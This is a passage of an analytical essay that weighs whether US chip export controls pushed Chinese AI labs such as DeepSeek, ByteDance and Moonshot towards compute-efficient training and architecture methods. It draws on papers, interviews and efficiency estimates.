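Thompson predicted that DeepSeek, given H100s, would have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. Nvidia has since come close to testing this by training a model with V3's design on 1,024 H100s. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that expert traffic between H100 servers takes 40 to 60 percent of training time without optimisation. DeepEP, the communication software that DeepSeek released in February 2025, cuts this to 30 to 40 percent. Adding a schedule that Nvidia calls a "DualPipe Equivalent" cuts it to less than 5 percent.

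Nvidia's engineers also gave 20 processing units on each chip to communication, although this made the matrix multiplications about 20 percent less efficient. This refutes the strong version of Thompson's claim, that the measure made sense only on an H800, because Nvidia's engineers could use as many unrestricted chips as they liked.

In Nvidia's test, H100s were no faster than DeepSeek's H800s. Nvidia reached 368 trillion operations a second per chip, while Zhao and colleagues report 385 for DeepSeek. Nvidia processed 1,412 tokens a second per chip and DeepSeek about 1,540. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia used general-purpose software and half as many chips. It also forced an even distribution of tokens among experts, which should have helped its result. But if the H800's slow NVLink had still been a serious handicap after DeepSeek's engineering, the H100s should have been faster.

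A larger cluster would not have solved the problem, because the extra chips would also have spent much of their time waiting. A lab with more chips gains more from reducing that waiting. At $2 per chip-hour, 32,000 H100s, the number Meta used for its largest Llama 4 model, would waste about $770,000 a day if they spent half their time waiting.

Thompson is more convincing about how labs were likely to behave. For a single run the size of V3, losing half the time to communication would have added only about $5 million, which a rich lab might have paid to avoid months of difficult engineering. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) similarly argues that constraints encouraged innovation in areas "that better-resourced market players neglected".

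Nvidia's measurements give this some support. Sending tokens to experts spread over 16 H100s took 5,774 microseconds with the standard method and 1,485 with HybridEP, Nvidia's software based on the same principle as DeepEP. So the usual tools had left a lot of speed unused on the best American chips. The shortage may well have led DeepSeek to fix this sooner than others would have. But Western labs that published their designs mostly trained dense models or models with a few large experts, which gave them less reason to work on the problem. Labs that keep their training software secret may have solved it already.

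Labs that can buy newer hardware now have less need for these measures. On Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 system, NVLink can reach all of V3's experts, and expert traffic takes about 20 percent of training time before any optimisation. Nvidia still uses HybridEP on this system. With 64 chips, it cuts the time to send out tokens by 27 percent, compared with half on H100s. This fits Thompson's remark that the easiest route for American labs was to pay Nvidia, although the system came too late to influence how anyone planned a model like V3.

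### Recovered speed and transferable gains

Some of this work recovered speed lost to the export rules. A lab that gives up tensor parallelism to avoid the H800's slow NVLink can at best train as fast as it would have on H100s, and the workaround takes engineers' time. This gives the lab no lead over an American competitor. Commentators who cite V3's performance on inferior chips as proof of superior efficiency count the recovered speed as if it were an advantage.

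Overlapping communication with calculation improves compute efficiency on almost any hardware, but DeepSeek published its methods, so the gain was not limited to Chinese labs. Nvidia built DeepEP into its training software and developed HybridEP as a branch of DeepSeek's code. *NCCL EP* (2026), which cites both, describes work towards a common interface for expert traffic in Nvidia's standard communication library. DeepSeek has also used ideas from abroad, crediting work by Aimuyo and colleagues at Cornell University, among others, for V4's communication software.

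V4 keeps a modified DualPipe and also overlaps communication with calculation in smaller steps. The software divides the experts on each chip into small groups, called waves. While the chip calculates for one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back results from the previous one. DeepSeek reports that this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the technique, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most. It tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, so a technique from the H800 period can also help Chinese labs use domestic hardware.

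The same work led DeepSeek to a rule for how much bandwidth a chip needs. Communication can hide completely behind calculation if

$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}}$$

where $C$ is the chip's arithmetic speed, $B$ is its interconnect bandwidth, and the right-hand side is the number of operations the model does for each byte it sends. For V4-Pro that number is 6,144, so each gigabyte a second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. Bandwidth beyond that point adds little.

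An H800 or H100 running at full FP8 speed would need about 322 gigabytes a second to meet this rule. The H100's NVLink provides 450 and the H800's only 200, so the export controls imposed a limit that software alone could not remove. In real training, chips run well below their peak speed and need less bandwidth. The H20 calculates so slowly that 48 gigabytes a second would be enough, which a single InfiniBand card can nearly always supply on paper.

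DeepSeek's design for a 16,384-chip network also saves money. It divides InfiniBand into eight separate planes, one for each chip in a server. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $4,400 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. V3 trained as fast on the multi-plane network as on a single-plane one. Any lab could use the design, whatever chips it has. DeepSeek itself gained little from it, because a simple two-layer network costs the same per chip for a cluster of 2,048 chips.

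## Other labs and other motives for saving compute

DeepSeek's network design would save money for any lab, and Chinese labs had reasons to save money unrelated to export controls. They had less capital than American labs and competed hard on price. DeepSeek also grew out of a company that was already building cheap computers before the controls. Each of these could have led to the same methods, so the claim that scarcity made the labs more efficient needs evidence that the chip shortage had an additional effect.

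### What DeepSeek's founder has said

Yu (2023) interviewed Liang Wenfeng for *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023, seven months after the first chip rules. Liang talked about money and did not bring up the rules. He said venture capitalists wanted quick returns and were wary of funding research. His view of innovation was close to the opposite of the scarcity claim. He called it "expensive and inefficient" and thought that cost and efficiency were critical mainly for people who were poor or whose industry did not depend on innovation. His example was OpenAI, which spent a lot of money before its breakthrough.

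ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the July 2024 interview in which Liang named chip bans as the company's problem. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. After 21 months of export controls, he still thought Chinese labs were behind on efficiency. Liang could not see inside American labs, so the figure is a guess. But it means that DeepSeek was trying to reach a level of efficiency that he believed labs with more chips already had.

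The interviewer asked why DeepSeek did not copy the design of Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did. Liang answered that copying it would be reasonable for a company that wanted to build applications. But DeepSeek wanted to reach artificial general intelligence, he said, so it had to find designs that gave "stronger model capability with limited resources". He also thought Llama was two generations behind the best designs in training efficiency and inference cost. By "limited resources" he may have meant chips, but every lab has limited resources, and DeepSeek had enough to let any researcher use the training cluster without approval.

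Liang was more direct about chips at a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, if a transcript that leaked in July is genuine. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript. Fortune (2026) reported that Liang paused a later fundraising round partly out of frustration with online reports of his remarks, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is authentic.

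In the Chinese text on the financial site Gelonghui, Liang said DeepSeek was interested in efficiency because its staff wanted ordinary people to be able to afford the models, and because more efficient calculation let the company train a larger model on the chips it had. He said large companies could add resources instead. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English version of the question session, he explains why American labs are worse at cutting costs: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

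Liang is making the scarcity claim here, and he should know DeepSeek's motives best. But he was talking to potential investors, who would like to hear that the company has a lasting cost advantage. He was also speaking two years after DeepSeek released V2, and he would presumably have wanted affordable models even without export controls.

Liang also said in the transcript that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s, and that most had arrived in the previous month or two, so it must have had fewer than 10,000 shortly before. SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025. If 30,000 of those were H20s, all 50,000 together would have matched about 24,500 H100s in arithmetic speed. So if Liang's figure is right, DeepSeek had much less compute in 2025 than SemiAnalysis believed.

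### A cheap supercomputer from before the controls

DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was already economising on hardware before the chip rules. Yu reports that its first AI supercomputer had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, Fire-Flyer 2, dates from 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), by An, Bi and colleagues, who built High-Flyer's cluster, describes its design. Nvidia's own A100 server connected its chips with NVLink, at 600 gigabytes a second. High-Flyer bought the plug-in PCIe version of the A100, whose chips exchanged data through the server's ordinary slots at about 64 gigabytes a second. Each server did 83 percent as much work as Nvidia's for 60 percent of the price, or 1.38 times as much work for the money. With a cheaper network as well, the whole cluster cost about half as much as one built from Nvidia's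 servers and used 40 percent less energy.

The engineers made up for the slow links with their own software, HFReduce, which combines the gradients that the chips have calculated from different data:

1. Each chip copies its gradients into the server's main memory.
2. The server's ordinary processor adds up the gradients from its eight chips.
3. The servers combine their totals over the network.
4. The software copies the result back to every chip.

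The copying does not use the chips' processing units, so they can keep calculating while it happens. DeepSeek wanted the same for V3, and its engineers complained about having to set aside 20 units on each H800 for communication.

High-Flyer could legally have bought A100s with full-speed NVLink in 2021. To save money, it chose links with less than a sixth of the bandwidth that the H800 later had. Thompson leaves this out when he argues that the H800 pushed DeepSeek into unusual engineering. The company already had engineers who knew how to work around slow links and overlap communication with calculation.

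The earlier habit does not explain everything about V3. High-Flyer's first models needed less traffic between chips than large language models do, and the company later added NVLink bridges between pairs of A100s to train language models. By then it was evidently willing to pay for faster links, so it might also have bought chips with the H100's links if it had been allowed to.

### Less money

Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285 billion for American ones, according to Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View. Their report appeared in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). A start-up with a twentieth of its competitor's money has to economise even if it can buy the best chips.

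The Toyota comparison supports this explanation. Azhar and Petrovic use it to argue that export controls produced an efficient competitor, as shortages had done in the Japanese car industry. But in their account Toyota lacked capital and paid a lot for steel, and no foreign government had cut off its supplies.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US congressional committee that China's focus on efficiency came from limited access to both compute and capital, and from the government's priorities. Liang said in the leaked transcript that Chinese labs could not get enough chips and also invested less than American ones.

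The two shortages are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to fund a lab that cannot spend the money on chips. By 2026, chip supply had become a tighter limit for DeepSeek than money. The company was raising about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), and Liang told investors that he would gladly spend all of it on Nvidia chips within six months. He did not expect to manage that, and thought that spending even 20 billion yuan in a year would be an excellent result for his purchasing department.

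Lack of money is also a poor explanation for any effort by China's largest technology companies to save compute. Liang said in 2024 that ByteDance's and Tencent's profits were not low by global standards, and that what China lacked for innovation was "definitely not capital".

### Price competition

DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024 by offering V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. According to Liang's account in ChinaTalk, Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product five days later. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

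Liang said that DeepSeek cut its price because new designs had already lowered its costs, and that he was surprised by how strongly competitors reacted. V2's mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention came before the price war, so the price war cannot have led DeepSeek to develop them. It could have influenced V3 and the later models of other labs, since those labs had to lower their costs or lose money on every answer.

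Azhar and Petrovic also describe fierce competition between Chinese labs. They mention researchers going back to work at one in the morning and an office with camp beds. The number of competitors may partly explain this. In the transcript, Liang counted about three companies building leading models in the United States and "far too many" in China.

But by 2026 he no longer thought that lower prices would bring DeepSeek many more customers. He said the company set its prices to recover the cost of a server in about ten months, and that doubling those prices would hardly reduce usage. He also argued that commercial companies have little motive to become more efficient, since lower prices mean less revenue. This is unconvincing, because a company can lower its costs without lowering its prices and keep the difference. Zhipu and MiniMax report gross margins of 50 and 70 percent, according to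 Huxiu, so they profit directly from cheaper inference.

American labs were cutting prices too. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at more than 60 percent below the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in August Google reduced the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 78 percent. Chinese models are also not always cheaper now. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Price competition is a good reason to save compute, but it applied to both American and Chinese labs, as one would expect under the common-trend view.

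### What visitors heard in 2026

In spring 2026 a group of mostly American writers and researchers visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies. At every lab, Azhar and Petrovic heard that the lab lacked compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher also on the trip, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that the supply of Nvidia chips was limiting everyone's progress and that the labs would obviously buy more if they could.

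The visitors drew different conclusions from this. Azhar and Petrovic thought the shortage had made the labs efficient. Kai Williams concluded in *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in Understanding AI, that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back. He cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Both conclusions can be true, because a lab that uses each chip well can still fall behind if it has too few.

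Lambert put more weight on how the labs work. Students do much of the core research, and he found them quick to drop old assumptions and willing to do unglamorous work that improves the final model. He thought there was less ego than in American labs, where researchers fight to get their own ideas into a model. These habits could improve efficiency however many chips a lab has, though they are hard to measure well on a short visit.

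These reports come largely from one trip, so they do not independently confirm each other. The labs also had an interest in impressing their guests. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a British visitor, points out that the guests had a role in the companies' international marketing. The writer accepted that the efficiency breakthroughs were real but doubted that Chinese AI was as innovative overall as state media claim.

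### Large companies with more chips

If the shortage drove the search for efficiency, the Chinese companies with the most chips should have done the least to save compute. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the clearest test. Huxiu describes it as having more money, compute and users than any other Chinese lab, and Lambert found that all the other labs feared it.

ByteDance has nevertheless published a lot on efficiency. In *MegaScale* (2024), Jiang, Lin and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips and used 55 percent of the chips' peak speed, 1.34 times as much as with Nvidia's standard software. In *Comet* (2025), ByteDance engineers split the traffic to and from experts into small pieces and overlapped it with calculation, much as DeepSeek did. This made mixture-of-experts models run 1.71 times as fast on average, and the company has used it on clusters of more than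 10,000 chips.

Large labs have their own reason to save compute, because the same speedup is more valuable on more chips, even if each chip is easier to replace. Making 12,288 chips 1.34 times as fast is like adding about 4,200 chips, while the same improvement on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 would be like adding about 700. Engineers cost roughly the same in both cases.

Alibaba had a similar reason. Its cloud business offers many models, and the chips running unpopular ones often sat almost idle. In *Aegaeon* (2025), engineers at Alibaba and researchers at Peking University let several models share a chip, switching between them partway through answers. In a test on Alibaba's own service, this cut the number of H20s needed from 1,192 to 213. The waste came from uneven demand, which any large cloud company has to deal with.

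At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute and put a great deal of it into new research, while Alibaba used most of its compute just to meet its delivery commitments. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks, in which he also says that designing algorithms and infrastructure together becomes "necessary" when you are poor, and that the very rich have little incentive to do it.

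Lin's remark is good evidence that the shortage shaped priorities even at a large company. It does not show that Alibaba would have ignored efficiency if it had had more chips. ByteDance, after all, did a lot of the kind of work that Lin describes as a necessity for labs with little compute.

Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, fits the scarcity claim better. Its Hunyuan-Large model, released in November 2024, has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The model's KV cache is about 95 percent smaller than it would be with ordinary attention. Its 80 heads share eight sets of keys and values, which reduces the cache to a tenth, and each pair of neighbouring layers shares one cache, which then halves it. The design mostly combined published ideas, taking the first method from Google and the second from researchers at MIT.

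Tencent may also have trained models on the H20. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility it used for training large models, though the evidence was indirect. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, which gives a lab a strong reason to activate fewer parameters. But Hunyuan-Large activates 13 percent of its parameters for each token, compared with 9 percent for DeepSeek-V2, which came out six months earlier. If Tencent did train Hunyuan-Large on H20s, the weaker chip did not lead to a sparser model than DeepSeek's.

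### Start-ups with fewer chips

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, has far fewer resources than ByteDance or Alibaba. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Moonshot was hiring someone to buy cloud computing, while the two larger companies have long run their own data centres. Moonshot's best-known work on efficiency is on the optimiser, which uses gradients to update a model's parameters.

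Most labs used an optimiser called AdamW, which adjusts the size of the step for each parameter separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each table of parameters as a whole. It keeps a running average $M$ of recent gradients and breaks it down into separate directions:

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ contain the directions, and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each one. Muon sets all the strengths to one and takes a step proportional to $UV^{\top}$. If the gradient is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, the model still moves equally far in both, so it also learns from the weaker signals.

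Jordan's team had tested Muon on small models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Moonshot made it work for larger ones. Moonshot added a term that keeps parameters from growing too large and scaled the steps so that tables of different shapes change at a similar rate. In its tests, Muon reached the same prediction error as AdamW with about 52 percent of the arithmetic.

Moonshot faced another problem in training Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, because some attention scores became so large that training was at risk of breaking down. Its solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score $S$ in each head after every step. If $S$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, QK-Clip multiplies both the query and the key parameters by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. With a limit of 100 and a score of 400, both sets of parameters are halved, and the score falls to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without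 any sudden jumps in the loss.

Muon may save less compute than Moonshot's tests suggest. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned each optimiser before comparing them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). The best ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for one with 1.2 billion. Moonshot also had a reason to use Muon besides a shortage of chips. In its report on K2, it emphasised that good training text was running out, so a model had to learn more from each token. American labs face the same shortage of text.

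Moonshot has also tried to make attention cheaper. In linear attention, a layer does not store a key and value for every token. It keeps one table $S$ of fixed size and updates it with each token's key $k_t$ and value $v_t$. The version that Moonshot built on uses this rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The first term partly erases what the table held under the current key, and the second writes in the new value. The number $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer does both. The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by a query. The work per token stays the same as the text gets longer, but a table of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of a long text.

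*Kimi Linear* (2025) therefore uses three linear layers for every layer of full attention, which removes three quarters of the growing cache. At the Beijing conference, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin reported a speed-up of six to ten times and better results than full attention on long tasks. Moonshot started from Gated DeltaNet, a 2024 design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia, and added finer control over what each part of the table forgets. Alibaba, a larger lab, had used Gated DeltaNet in the same three-to-one pattern in Qwen3-Next, a month before Kimi Linear.

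MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, went further with linear attention and then gave it up. Its MiniMax-01 model, from January 2025, had seven linear layers for every layer of full attention. The company calculated that M1, the reasoning model it built on this design, needed a quarter as much arithmetic as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. In October 2025 it released M2 with full attention in every layer.

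MiniMax explained the decision in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). In small models, the mixed design had done as well as full attention on standard tests, but in larger ones it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also immature. It used chips inefficiently in training and worked poorly with common ways of speeding up inference. MiniMax expected attention that used less compute to become worthwhile later, as texts grew longer and chips improved more slowly.

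US rules on chip sales to China were stricter in October 2025 than in January, because Nvidia by then needed a licence to sell the H20 there. MiniMax still chose the design that needed more computation. A shortage of compute gives a lab a reason to try methods that use less of it, but those methods may still fail.

### A lab short of compute without export controls

The French company Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, but it had far less money than OpenAI or Google, and it built efficient models from the start. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, combined grouped-query attention with short attention windows and outperformed a Llama 2 model nearly twice its size. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, followed in December, a month before DeepSeek published its own mixture-of-experts design. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Mistral Large, released in February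 2024, had cost less than €20 million to train.

So Mistral, which was short only of money, made many of the same choices as DeepSeek, some of them earlier. But it mostly applied methods that others had published, and none of its own methods became as widely used as MLA. The very large model it released in December 2025 closely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3. Limited capital seems to be enough to make a lab use compute efficiently, but Mistral's record doesn't show whether export controls can make a lab more inventive.

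### Did more shortage bring more invention?

The table lists the Chinese labs roughly from best to worst supplied with chips, followed by Mistral. The order is uncertain because the companies do not publish how many chips they have or how many they use for research.

| Lab | Access to compute | Main work on efficiency | Earlier work it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Best in China | Faster training on very large clusters | Nvidia's training software |
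| Alibaba | Own data centres | Sharing chips between models; Qwen3-Next | Gated DeltaNet |
| Tencent | Own data centres | Small KV cache in Hunyuan-Large | Methods from Google and MIT |
| DeepSeek | Own cluster, far fewer chips | MLA, sparse attention, FP8 training | Methods from Google and Microsoft, among others |
| MiniMax | Start-up with limited supply | Linear attention, dropped in 2025 | Earlier research on linear attention |
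| Moonshot | Start-up that rents compute | Muon for large models; Kimi Linear | Muon; Gated DeltaNet |
| Mistral | Limited money, no export controls | Economical small and mixture-of-experts models | Methods from Google, among others |

DeepSeek and Moonshot have probably influenced other labs' model designs more than Tencent has, although Tencent had more chips. This is what we would expect if scarcity made labs more efficient, but ByteDance and MiniMax's return to full attention don't fit the pattern. Zhipu should be one of the most constrained labs, because it has been on the US Entity List since January 2025 and American companies can't sell to it without a licence. Yet it adopted its main method of saving compute in attention from DeepSeek.

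Seven labs are too few to settle the question, and six of them were under the same controls. The pattern also depends heavily on DeepSeek, which differs from the others in more than chip supply. It had a rich parent, engineers with years of practice on cheap hardware, and no pressure to build consumer products. Lambert found that other Chinese labs respected it most for its taste in research.

A severe shortage may also prevent invention. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and that some improvements bring larger gains to labs with more compute. Liang complained in the leaked transcript that Chinese researchers had fewer chances to experiment and that this held back their development. He also said that looking for entirely new ideas needs very few chips. Both claims can be true at different stages. MiniMax could test linear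 attention on small models with little compute, but discovered the weakness only when it trained larger ones.

A shortage of compute may affect the kind of research a lab does more than how inventive it is. According to Huxiu, several Chinese labs accept only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20 percent, which favours proven methods with large gains. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, told the Beijing conference that Chinese teams could improve on an established approach with "very few GPUs and very high efficiency". He thought they were worse at finding new approaches because they were reluctant to take risks, which he attributed to China's economy, business environment and culture.

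## Measuring whether Chinese labs get more from their compute

Seven labs are too few to isolate the effect of scarcity, but other researchers have used larger samples. Some have counted software projects and papers before and after the export controls, and others have estimated how much capability hundreds of models gained from their training compute. These approaches measure different things, since Chinese researchers may have worked harder on efficiency without getting more from each chip than Americans do. They may also get more from each chip for reasons unrelated to the controls.

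### Did the controls change what people worked on?

The most direct test comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They looked at what happened around four US policy decisions:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking
- the first controls on advanced chips, on 7 October 2022
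- the rules of 17 October 2023 that blocked the H800
- a further revision of the export rules on 2 December 2024

Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. For each decision, they compared the weekly number of forks per project around that date with the number in the week before it. They did this separately for China and the United States, and for projects related to language models and other software.

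Language-model projects gained an average of 0.143 forks a week in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American series. Jin and colleagues read this as a shift by Chinese developers towards open models that no foreign government can cut off. They may be right, but forks measure how many people use open models, not how much a lab gets out of its chips.

The figures also depend on a rough way of locating programmers. Jin and colleagues inferred region from the time of day, assigning forks in hours 0 to 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the researchers kept those times, the Chinese series covers 18 hours and includes the whole working day in London and Delhi and the morning in New York. A rise spread evenly across the day would then look three times as large in China as in the United States. The reported difference is twelvefold,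 but programmers do not work evenly around the clock, so the method could produce more than a threefold difference.

The baseline for October 2022 is doubtful too. The week before the rules, from 30 September to 6 October, almost coincided with China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen after it anyway. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, which should remove much of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 revision, and programmers would have copied a popular new model whatever the rules were.

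Their count of research papers is closer to the scarcity claim. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for work on six topics: compressing models, fine-tuning them cheaply, faster inference, cheaper training, saving memory, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each topic and quarter $q$ they calculated

$$(CN_q - US_q) - (CN_{2022Q3} - US_{2022Q3})$$

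where $CN$ and $US$ are the Chinese and American counts. After the 2022 controls, the Chinese counts rose relative to the American ones.

Because the formula uses raw counts, faster growth in Chinese AI research as a whole would produce the same result. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. China's output then triples and America's doubles, while efficiency remains a tenth of the total in both. China now publishes 200 more efficiency papers and the United States 100 more, so the formula gives China a relative rise of 100, although neither country has changed its priorities. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI research grew much faster than American research. They also count a paper once for each author, so larger Chinese teams would raise the figure further.

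The series starts in 2022, so it covers only three quarters before the October controls, too few to tell whether Chinese work on efficiency was already growing faster. A better test would compare the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency, starting several years earlier. The study's results fit the scarcity claim and the common-trend view about equally well.

### How much compute did it take to invent these methods?

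A lab short of chips can also run fewer experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek V3 and uses published experiments to estimate how much compute it took to develop each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s.

DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for V3: its mixture-of-experts design, MLA, its load balancing, a form of multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens ahead) and a test of "fill in the middle" (training it to complete a gap in a text). Multi-token prediction and fill in the middle built on earlier work at American companies. The count of five may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own research. It could also understate DeepSeek's contribution, because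 it gives MLA no more weight than a minor adjustment.

Barnett's estimates also show that DeepSeek's inventions took a lot of compute to develop. Four of the five are among the eight most compute-intensive methods on the list. The experiments for MLA needed about 1.56 × 10²³ operations, or nearly 5 percent of the compute used to train V3. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, they would take eight H100s a year and a half, and DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s just over two days. DeepSeek's methods rank high partly because they are recent, and the compute behind new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. Still, a lab with only a handful of chips could hardly have run the same experiments.

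These estimates miss unpublished failed experiments, so the real totals were probably higher. They also come from a period when leading labs had plenty of compute. Barnett accepts that scarcity could push researchers towards smaller experiments and different kinds of invention. The data therefore suggest that DeepSeek had enough compute to invent things, but do not show whether it would have invented less if it had more compute.

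In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by being more efficient. Many Chinese labs are in this position. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models. These approaches close the gap only if they help that lab more than they help the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage.

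Epoch AI saw some reason to expect more invention from poorer labs, because they need large savings and their smaller training runs waste less money when a risky idea fails. But it thought richer labs probably had the advantage overall, because they can run more experiments and pay more to attract researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI also pointed out that OpenAI and Google had produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models.

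Google's researchers trained the original Transformer models on one machine with eight chips, according to Barnett, so the invention didn't depend on the company's vast computing resources. This weakens the historical argument. The argument about experiments is stronger, because some methods show their benefits only in large models.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested whether efficiency gains depend on scale by training small language models with different methods. The methods they expected to help at any size made training up to 3.5 times as efficient when combined. The methods they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse and only caught up with the baseline as the models grew. They put mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention in this second group, partly because both need a lot of hardware to help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic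 Progress in AI* (2025) likewise attributes most of the measured progress in efficiency to a gain that grows with scale, the switch from an older design to the Transformer.

If this is right, some of the methods that made DeepSeek famous help a lab with ten times as many chips more than they help DeepSeek, and that lab can copy them from DeepSeek's papers. A lab with fewer chips could therefore be more inventive and still gain no lasting lead in efficiency.

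### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

The most familiar evidence that Chinese labs get more from their compute is a comparison of DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours to train, while Llama took 30.84 million H100 hours. Sanderson and colleagues judged Llama's performance to be similar or worse, which makes V3 about eleven times as efficient by GPU hours. They warned that the models used different chips and also differed in several methods.

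The difference in chips matters little, since the H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed. V3 took fewer hours mainly because it is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama is dense. In DeepSeek's own controlled tests, mixture-of-experts models used 2.5 to 5.5 times less compute than dense ones. Much of the elevenfold gap therefore reflects Meta's decision to train a dense model when mixture-of-experts models were already well known.

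V3 also came out five months after Llama 3.1, and labs everywhere improve their methods in that time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three roughly consistent estimates of the yearly gain. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold gain per year, and Amodei guessed fourfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It tracks the least training compute any model has used so far to reach each level of capability, and finds that this minimum halves every two months.

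| Estimate | Gain per year | Expected gain in five months | Part of the elevenfold gap left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| MIRI | 60 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

On the three lower estimates of the general trend, V3 was six or seven times as efficient as one would expect from Llama. On MIRI's higher estimate, it was only twice as efficient as expected. MIRI's estimate describes how quickly later models catch up with a level that another model has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Chinese labs have mostly been followers, and a follower can look very efficient next to the original leader without being more efficient than other followers.

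DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is V3's chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 each. At the same price, Llama's chip-hours would cost about $62 million. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS stressed that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data.

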